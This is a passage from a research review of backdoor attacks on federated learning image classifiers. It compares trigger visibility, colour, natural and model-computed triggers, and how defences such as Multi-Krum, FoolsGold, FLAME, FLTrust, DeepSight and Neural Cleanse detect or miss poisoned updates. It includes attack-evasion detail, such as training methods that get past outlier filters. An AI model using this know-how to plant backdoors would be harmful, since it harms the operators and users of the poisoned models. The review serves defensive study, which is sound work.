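Training on a weaker trigger could even help the attacker. It raised the final ASR by about 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 compared with attacks that used one strength throughout, with no gain on Tiny ImageNet. On Fashion-MNIST, the only dataset on which Shokri Kalisa tested durability, the backdoor lasted 173 rounds before its ASR fell below 50%, compared with 125 for the one-strength attacks. The main experiments gave every client the same mix of classes, which makes them less realistic than most of the work described so far.

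The thesis measures visibility partly by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared change per pixel)

The unit is the decibel, and a higher value means a smaller change. A wave of strength Δ has a mean squared change of Δ²/2, so the formula gives 11.1 dB for a strength of 100 and 31.1 dB for a strength of 10. Shokri Kalisa measured 12.0 dB and 31.0 dB on CIFAR-10. The small difference at strength 100 probably arises because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255.

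PSNR poorly predicts what people notice because it averages over the whole image. Anyone would see a small square at the maximum strength of 255, yet it scored 23.8, much better than the strong wave. Shokri Kalisa acknowledges that the available measures penalise large triggers too heavily.

The improved visibility scores also describe the training images, which only an auditor would see. The higher ASR depends on a stronger trigger at prediction time, when other people may see it. However, training with a faint trigger lets the attacker choose how strong a trigger to use at prediction time. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained at strength 20 or below still responded to a test wave of strength 20, while one trained at 100 did not.

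Training with a fainter trigger made the attack more conspicuous to the server. Shokri Kalisa compared malicious and honest updates on CIFAR-10 using cosine distance, which measures differences in direction. The gap was about 0.03 with a training trigger strength of 15 and 0.08 with a strength of 3. The suggested reason is that a very weak trigger gives the network too little to detect, so training pushes the ordinary features of other classes towards the target class. The gap in straight-line distance was also larger at first for the weaker trigger, but it disappeared later in training.

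### Colour

Two triggers with the same shape and opacity can differ in colour. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) tested such triggers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Ten clients, two of them malicious, trained a network to classify hair as black, blond, brown or grey. Each malicious client had 1,000 images, and an image-editing model had added a mask or sunglasses, in black or white, to 300 of them.

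The labels were source-specific. One attack relabelled black hair as blond, and the other did the reverse. Each attack ran once with plain poisoning, and once with a more elaborate malicious training method called SABLE against a server that used Multi-Krum, a rule that discards outlying updates. The table gives the average ASR and its standard deviation.

| Trigger and attack | Black, plain | White, plain | Black, SABLE | White, SABLE |
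|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
| Mask, blond hair to black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

A white trigger worked better when the target was blond hair, and a black trigger worked better when it was black hair. Herath and colleagues put the advantage of the closer colour at roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. Six of the eight gaps fit that range, but the other two are 8.6 and 14.3 points.

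The largest gap is also the least reliable. The black mask averaged 71.8% with a standard deviation of 35.5 points, so it must have failed badly in some measurements. Its average clean accuracy was only 78.7%, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points, so some of these models also performed poorly on the main task. The consistent direction of all eight comparisons is better evidence than the size of any one gap, although the comparisons are not independent because the masks and sunglasses were added to the same pool of photographs.

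The tables also do not show how much of the advantage comes from the backdoor, because they contain only models under attack. A white mask might make even a clean model slightly more likely to predict "blond", because it adds a large light area near the hair. With two colours and two target classes, the experiment cannot separate the effect of colour from that of brightness. Since the labels are source-specific, the results may not carry over to all-to-one triggers.

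### Natural-looking triggers

Sunglasses are visible but do not look suspicious. *Beyond Corner Patches*, an earlier 2026 paper by the same three researchers, introduced SABLE and argued that testing only with artificial patches can make federated learning look safer than it is. They reason that a patch is unlike anything in normal photographs, which may make the attack easier for a defence to isolate.

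Eight clients, two of them malicious, took part in every round. In the hair-colour task, the trigger was a pair of sunglasses and the target label was "black hair". In the traffic-sign task, the trigger was the blue cap described earlier, and the malicious clients relabelled only stop signs. SABLE trains the network to represent an edited photograph differently from its original, while keeping the malicious update close to the shared model. The comparison attack used ordinary poisoning without scaling.

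With a ResNet-18 on hair colour, SABLE had only a small advantage under plain averaging, with an ASR of 81.3% compared with 77.2%. The gap was larger under Multi-Krum, at 84.5% compared with 52.1%. The corresponding figures for traffic signs were 98.4% and 63.4%.

These results do not show that natural triggers are more dangerous than corner patches. The paper includes no corner-patch attack, and the comparison attack appears to use the same edited photographs as SABLE, so the gap reflects how the malicious clients trained rather than how the trigger looked. Ordinary poisoning with natural sunglasses lost much of its effect under Multi-Krum, and the researchers write that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past defences. Their advice to test more than one kind of trigger is reasonable, but measuring how much corner patches understate the threat would require an experiment with white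 bars and sunglasses under the same training method.

A natural trigger also has a disadvantage that the grid does not, because honest clients may have photographs of people in sunglasses labelled with the correct hair colour, and training on them would work against the backdoor. Other people's sunglasses could also set off the backdoor by accident. An auditor would still find a blond person labelled as having black hair.

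### Triggers computed from the model

An attacker can also let an algorithm choose the pattern. IBA, A3FL and FTA search for a trigger that readily makes the current model predict the target class. Such a pattern can be fainter than an arbitrary mark because it uses features the model already responds to. This search is easier in federated learning than in the central training that Chen and colleagues studied, because every selected client receives the current model.

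All three attacks aim to be hard to remove or detect, but they do not mean the same thing by stealth:

- IBA looks for a small visible change to the image. *SABRE-FL* (2025), a paper on defending federated learning with text prompts, describes it as combining a visually stealthy trigger with changes to parameters that normal training is unlikely to update. Those parameter changes are meant to make the backdoor last.
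- A3FL adapts its trigger to the changing model so that later training is less likely to remove the backdoor. This is mainly a matter of persistence, and the trigger need not be faint.
- FTA, the attack in Chen's thesis, produces a different faint pattern for each image. It also tries to make the features of triggered images resemble those of real target-class images, so that the malicious update looks more like an honest one. The thesis judges stealth by the visible difference between images and by whether the attack gets past eight defences.

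A claim that one of these attacks is "stealthier" than the grid may therefore mean that the trigger is harder for a person to see, that the attack is harder for the server to detect, or both. A high success rate may also overstate the backdoor's effect, because a computed trigger may partly fool even a clean model, as Dao and colleagues found with IBA.

### Whether a fainter trigger costs success

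When the pattern, its size, the training and the number of poisoned images stay the same, lowering the trigger's visibility usually reduces the ASR. The clearest evidence is from CIFAR-100, where the ASR fell from 97% to 8% when Shokri Kalisa reduced the strength of the wave from 100 to 10 in both training and testing. The final ASR did not fall on Tiny ImageNet, so the effect also depends on the dataset and network.

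Comparisons between different triggers can hide this drawback. Qin and colleagues blended the Hello Kitty cartoon into CIFAR-10 images at an opacity of 0.2 and compared it with a 3×3 grid. With a ResNet-18 under FedAvg, the ASR was 97.5% for the cartoon and 89.2% for the grid. With a small convolutional network, it was 76.7% for the cartoon and 76.5% for the grid, and on handwritten characters the grid did better.

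The cartoon covered all 1,024 pixels, while the grid covered 9, so the cartoon's faintness does not explain its success. Even at an opacity of 0.2, the cartoon could change the image by as much as turning 205 black pixels white (1,024 × 0.2). An attacker can thus make up for low opacity by covering more of the image. Chen and colleagues made up for it with more poisoned images or a stronger trigger at test time. An attacker can also compute the trigger from the model, but this requires more than altering images and labels.

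In federated learning, making the trigger hard to see is worthwhile mainly when people will look at the images during use. Making it fainter in the training images hides nothing from the server, and a very faint trigger may make the update easier to recognise.

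## What defences can detect

The server can look for side effects of poisoning even though it never receives an image. Scaling up an update gives it an unusually large norm, relabelling images to one class shifts the last layer, and a fixed pattern gives the finished model a shortcut that a defender can search for. The table groups defences by the side effect they rely on.

| What the defence examines | What creates the trace | Examples |
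|---|---|---|
| Size of an update | Scaling and extra passes over the data | Norm clipping with noise |
| Distance from other updates | Training on false labels | Multi-Krum, median, geometric median |
| Similarity between updates | Several attackers with one target class | FoolsGold, FLAME |
| Agreement with a trusted update | Changes that clean images do not call for | FLTrust |
| Changes in the last layer | Relabelling to a single class | DeepSight |
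| The model's response to patterns | One small trigger that works on every class | Neural Cleanse, FLIP |
| A client's images | The same pixels in many images with one label | FL-PBM |

### The size of an update

Norm clipping sets a maximum length C for updates. The length ‖u‖ of an update u is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. If ‖u‖ is greater than C, the server multiplies the update by C/‖u‖, which reduces its length to C but keeps its direction. The server then averages the updates and often adds a little random noise to every parameter to weaken any remaining backdoor.

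Lian and colleagues set C to the median length of honest updates over 300 clean rounds, which was about 4.8 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If an attacker multiplies an update of that length by 100, clipping shrinks it back to its original length. Dao and colleagues tested attackers who sent scaled updates in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% with clipping.

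Clipping does much less against attackers who do not scale up their updates. In the 300-round attack, it lowered the ASR only from 58.2% to 48.9%, presumably because most malicious updates were not much longer than honest ones.

Stronger noise would remove more of the backdoor, but it also lowers accuracy on the main task. On CIFAR-10, Lian and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per parameter reduced clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and 0.005 reduced it by 16.1 points. They settled on 0.0005, which reduced it by 0.8 points.

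### Distance from the other updates

False labels push a malicious client's parameters in a direction that honest data does not support, so its update may lie far from the rest. Multi-Krum uses this in three steps, for n updates of which at most f are malicious:

1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours.
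3. It averages the updates with the lowest scores and discards the others.

Suppose five clients each change a single parameter, by 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.50, and f is 1. Each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The score of 0.12 is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002, while the score of 0.50 is 0.37² + 0.38² = 0.28, so the server discards the 0.50 update.

The median and the geometric median do not discard any client's update. The median takes the middle value of each parameter separately, which is 0.12 here. The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

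Karakulev and colleagues compared these rules against their double-equals-sign trigger, with 20 clients and α = 0.5. The table shows the ASR.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, 4 malicious | Fashion-MNIST, 8 malicious | CIFAR-10, 4 malicious | CIFAR-10, 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Median | 12% | 97% | 47% | 100% |
| Geometric median | 11% | 95% | 15% | 96% |
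| Multi-Krum | 1% | 1% | 8% | 8% |

Both medians failed with eight malicious clients, although honest clients were still in the majority. Multi-Krum worked in every case, but the researchers had set it to keep 16 or 12 updates, exactly the number of honest clients. A real server does not know that number. Their own method matched Multi-Krum without needing that number, by weighting each client by its estimated probability of being honest. The remaining 8% on CIFAR-10 may be ordinary errors, since the attack relabelled aeroplanes as ships and even a clean model mistakes some aeroplanes for ships.

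### Similarity between attackers

FoolsGold assumes that attackers who share a goal send similar updates. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds and compares the directions of these totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two totals that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It then gives less weight in the average to clients whose totals closely match another client's. A lone attacker has no accomplice to match, so FoolsGold is unlikely to reduce that client's weight.

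FLAME also compares the directions of updates but assumes that honest clients form the largest group. It clusters the updates, rejects those outside the largest cluster, clips the rest and adds noise.

Xie and colleagues tested their split trigger against FoolsGold in 2020, and the result became a standard argument that splitting a trigger makes an attack stealthy. On MNIST, four attackers who each used one bar of the trigger had an attack success rate of 91.55% in round 30, compared with 2.91% for a single attacker who used the complete trigger.

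However, the weights in their appendix suggest that FoolsGold detected almost nothing on MNIST. The single attacker had a weight of 1.00, and the four attackers had weights of 0.99 or 1.00 each, for a combined 3.98. On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold reduced the weights of three of the four attackers to between 0.26 and 0.37, but the combined weight of all four was 1.82, still more than the single attacker's 0.79. Xie and colleagues attribute the four attackers' success to this larger total, but the total is larger because there are more attackers, and four attackers with the complete trigger might have had the same advantage.

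The paper's test of RFA, a rule based on the geometric median, has a similar problem. On MNIST, the split-trigger updates were on average 1.0 to 1.5 units from the median, and the single attacker's update was 2.6 units away. The paper presents this as evidence that the split trigger is stealthier. But four attackers among ten clients pull the median towards their own updates much more than one attacker can, which also shortens their distance from it.

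Against Multi-Krum, the single attacker failed on every dataset, but the four attackers succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Together, they supplied four of the twelve updates in every round.

Dao and colleagues gave fixed-pattern and split-trigger attacks the same share of malicious clients and found the opposite under FoolsGold. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern had an attack success rate (ASR) of 86.5%, compared with 22.6% for the split trigger.

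### Agreement with a trusted update

FLTrust requires the server to have a small set of clean images, called the root dataset. In every round, the server trains the shared model on these images to obtain a reference update, and then judges each client's update against it:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the two updates and replaces negative values with zero. The result is the client's trust score.
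2. It stretches or shrinks the client's update to the length of the reference.
3. It averages the updates, weighting each by its trust score.

If three clients have cosine similarities of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, their weights are 62.5%, 37.5% and 0%. The rescaling also cancels any scaling by the attacker.

Part of a malicious update only teaches the model to respond to the trigger, and training on clean images would not produce that part. But in the standard recipe, 44 or 59 of the 64 images in a malicious batch are clean, so the update may still agree fairly well with the reference. Dao and colleagues also object that a server with its own clean data contradicts the privacy premise of federated learning.

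### Changes in the last layer

All-to-one relabelling heavily skews a malicious client's training labels towards one class. DeepSight estimates this skew from changes in the model's last layer. For each class, it adds up the absolute changes in the weights and bias, squares the total and divides it by the sum of these squares over all classes. If a few classes account for most of the change, the client probably trained on a narrow range of labels. DeepSight then clusters the updates and rejects clusters that contain many suspicious ones.

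The bias gradients for all-to-one relabelling show why this could work. With ten equally common classes, the gradient for the target class is nine times as large as that for any other class, so the target accounts for 0.9²/(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) = 90% of the squared change. This figure is the same for 5 and 20 poisoned images per batch, but it ignores the contribution that clean images make in practice.

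In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, DeepSight caught 93.7% of malicious updates with the fixed pattern on FEMNIST but only 10.4% on CIFAR-10. The way the data is divided among clients may explain much of the difference. Each FEMNIST client is one writer, who uses many of the 62 characters, so a client with 31% of its labels in one class stands out. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.5, many honest clients have that large a share of their labels in one class.

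### The same defences with equal attackers

Lian and colleagues tested four defences against the same four attackers with complete, split and overlapping triggers. The server selected clients at random. The figures are averages over five runs, measured at the end of the 200-round attack.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust kept the ASR below 3% for all three kinds of trigger. These low values probably include ordinary misclassifications. With Multi-Krum, the model classified 88.4% of clean Fashion-MNIST images correctly. If its errors were evenly spread, it would assign about 1.3% of images to any one wrong class, and the ASR with Multi-Krum was 1.4%.

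CIFAR-10 was harder to defend. The table gives the results for the complete and split triggers with ResNet-18, including the share of malicious updates that the server accepted.

| Defence | ASR, complete | ASR, split | Accepted, complete | Accepted, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 86.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Clipping with noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% | 100% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% | 16.6% |
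| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% | 58.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |

Splitting the trigger did not help the attackers get past any of these defences. The server accepted slightly fewer split-trigger updates than complete-trigger updates, and the ASR was lower in every row. The ASR may be lower because a few accepted updates can teach the model the complete trigger, while the split trigger needs accepted updates from clients with different bars.

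Acceptance rates alone do not measure how well a defence works. FLTrust accepted more than half of the malicious updates but still reduced the ASR more than FLAME did, because it also rescales updates and weights them unequally. FLAME had the lowest clean accuracy of the four defences, 81.5% with the complete trigger, compared with 84.5% for Multi-Krum and 86.5% for FLTrust.

Clipping with noise was inconsistent on the easier datasets. It stopped both triggers on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the complete trigger still had an ASR of 66.2%. The split trigger's ASR there was 2.2%, though it had reached only 40.6% without a defence.

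These results do not fully refute the 2020 findings on Multi-Krum, because Xie and colleagues did not select the attackers at random. Nobody has compared complete and split triggers under these defences with all four attackers always present.

Such tests are also sensitive to implementation errors. Lian and colleagues at first passed batch normalisation statistics (running averages of a layer's outputs) through the defences along with the trained parameters, which broke the CIFAR-10 runs. After they corrected this, the ASR fell under Multi-Krum but rose under FLTrust, where the share of accepted malicious updates went from about 26% to about 60%.

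### Searching the model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse ignores the updates and examines a finished model. For each class k, it searches for a mask m and a pattern δ that minimise

average loss of f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ) for label k + λ × (size of m)

over a set of clean images x. The first term is low when the stamped images all receive label k, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers a small mask. For an ordinary class, the search usually has to change much of the image. For the target class of a backdoor, it may find a small pattern close to the real trigger, so an unusually small mask is the warning sign. The defender can then stamp the recovered pattern on clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model to ignore it.

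This trace comes from combining a small fixed pattern with all-to-one labels. A source-specific trigger is harder to find this way because the attack doesn't need a small pattern that works on images of every class.

FLIP moves the search for triggers to the clients. Each client that uses it looks for possible triggers in the model, stamps them on its own images and trains on those images with the correct labels. Training by honest clients then works directly against the backdoor, which ordinary federated training does only incidentally.

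Lian and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and two simpler repairs on backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images. Fine-tuning trains the model a little longer on clean images. Fine-pruning first removes channels in the last convolutional stage that respond little to clean images, and then fine-tunes. Both repairs failed, as the attack success rate hardly changed on ResNet-18 and rose by a few points on VGG-11, while clean accuracy fell by about 5 points.

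Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR to between 12% and 58%, as the table shows.

| Network and position of the bars | Trigger in training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, close together | Complete | 87.0% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, close together | Split | 86.4% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | Complete | 85.7% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-18, in the corners | Split | 92.7% | 58.4% |
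| VGG-11, close together | Complete | 81.1% | 27.7% |
| VGG-11, close together | Split | 75.4% | 19.0% |

The repair lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Much of this loss probably comes from retraining on only 100 images, since plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about 5 points without removing anything. More clean data might reduce the loss, but a federated server may not have any.

No repair removed the complete trigger (ASR below 20%) but left a single bar that worked on at least half of the images. Such a bar could have remained, because single bars can work as triggers in models trained on pieces of the pattern.

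The position of the bars made more difference. With the bars in the corners, the split trigger led the complete one by an average of 7.1 points before the repair. After the repair, it led in all five runs, by 13.0 to 47.7 points. Lian and colleagues do not establish why corner pieces resist the search better. They also tested each repair in only one configuration, so other settings might narrow the gap.

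### Filtering images on the client

FL-PBM, the defence by Wehbi and colleagues, looks for poisoned images before training starts, on the only device that has them. It handles the images of each label separately:

1. It adds a harmless trigger of its own to the images, as a baseline that makes clean and poisoned images easier to separate.
2. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each image to a few numbers that capture most of the variation.
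3. It divides the images into two groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits two bell-shaped clusters to those numbers. It treats the larger group as clean and the smaller as suspicious, and accepts the division only if the groups are very clearly separated.
4. It takes off the harmless trigger and excludes the suspicious group from training. In the remaining images that most resemble that group, it blurs the area where the trigger seems to be.

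All-to-one poisoning leaves a clear trace because it gives the label "bird" to images of lorries, dogs and ships that all contain the same white bars.

Wehbi and colleagues tested FL-PBM on the ten largest classes of GTSRB and of a Belgian traffic-sign dataset. The trigger was a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides, placed in one corner of the image, and 30% of the clients selected in each round were malicious. On GTSRB with non-IID data and one trigger, the ASR was about 100% under plain averaging and close to 0% with FL-PBM. Clean accuracy with FL-PBM was about 90% in this setting.

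FL-PBM assumes that the larger group is clean, which suits this test better than the standard recipe. In the test, malicious clients poisoned 30% to 70% of the images in a source class, so real target-class images could remain the majority under the target label. Under the standard recipe, a balanced MNIST batch can contain 20 poisoned images labelled "2" and only about four real 2s. FL-PBM would treat the poisoned images as clean and discard the real 2s. With 5 poisoned images, the two groups are about equal.

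A malicious client could also skip the filter, so Wehbi and colleagues run it in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the device that the client cannot alter. Most attackers in this literature control local training completely. FL-PBM therefore addresses a weaker attacker than the server-side defences do.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

Many of these methods treat unusual updates as suspicious, but non-IID data makes honest updates unusual too. Ben Ghali and colleagues list four ways clients' data can differ: class mix, the appearance of images within a class, quality and amount. Most experiments imitate only differences in class mix and amount, because the other two are hard to simulate.

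Differences between clients' data help the attacker hide. Xie and colleagues found that the split trigger got past the RFA and FoolsGold defences more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet when these differences were larger.

The defences also cause false alarms. Dao and colleagues found that, in rounds without an attacker, FLAME rejected 39.3% of honest updates and DeepSight rejected 25.6%. Without any attack, training with the median from the start gave a clean accuracy of 54.1% on FEMNIST, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. FoolsGold gave only 10.2%, perhaps because it penalised honest writers for resembling one another.

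No detector in the benchmark was reliable on both datasets. Multi-Krum caught 83.0% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10 but 26.3% on FEMNIST, even though the researchers gave it the number of malicious clients in every round. DeepSight caught a larger share on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10.

Some defences appeared to make the attack more effective. On CIFAR-10, the fixed pattern had an ASR of 84.2% with FLAME, compared with 58.2% with no defence. FLAME caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, and every honest update it rejects gives the remaining updates, including the malicious ones it missed, more weight. Lian and colleagues measured a much lower ASR with FLAME on the same dataset, 27.7%, but they had 4 malicious clients instead of 10 and poisoned a quarter as many images per batch.

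The server's learning rate may also exaggerate the harm. In several of Dao and colleagues' tests of other aggregation rules, the backdoor reached a higher ASR than under plain averaging and then faded much faster. Raising the server's learning rate has the same two effects, and Dao and colleagues mention a standard rate of 0.1 only for defences that use a server learning rate. Rules such as the median may therefore have run at an effective rate of 1.

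### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation removes most of these traces. The usual method masks each update with random numbers that cancel in the total. Suppose two clients want to send 0.4 and 0.1 and have privately agreed on the number 7.3. One client adds it and sends 7.7, and the other subtracts it and sends −7.2. The server learns nothing useful from either number alone, but their sum is 0.5, the correct total. With many clients, each pair agrees on such numbers for every parameter.

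Multi-Krum, FoolsGold, FLAME, FLTrust and DeepSight all need individual updates, so they cannot run in their usual form. The server cannot clip individual updates either, and would have to rely on clients to clip their own or to prove cryptographically that they had. It can still add noise to the total, search the finished model for a trigger or ask clients to filter their images. Lian and colleagues note that defences of this kind reduce clean accuracy or need trusted resources, such as clean data or protected hardware.

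A system designer therefore has to choose between hiding clients' updates from the server and letting the server inspect them for attacks. Cryptographic versions of some filters can reduce the conflict, but they add computation. All the benchmark results above depend on the server being able to read every update.

### Tests on one fixed patch

A defence that stops the white bars may not work against backdoors in general. Dao and colleagues tested their six detectors on CIFAR-10 against triggers computed from the model. Multi-Krum held the ASR of the fixed pattern to 12.2% but that of A3FL only to 60.5%. IBA reached 100% with every detector. Its trigger often fooled even a clean model, so rejecting every malicious update could not have brought its ASR close to zero.

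More generally, attackers who adapt to a known defence can weaken some of these filters, as SABLE did with Multi-Krum.

Even for fixed patterns, most tests place the trigger in only one position and measure only the effect of the complete trigger. None of the fifteen papers that Lian and colleagues examined reports whether a single bar still activates the backdoor after a defence. In their own repair tests, no single bar did, but they tested only Neural Cleanse, on two networks and one dataset.
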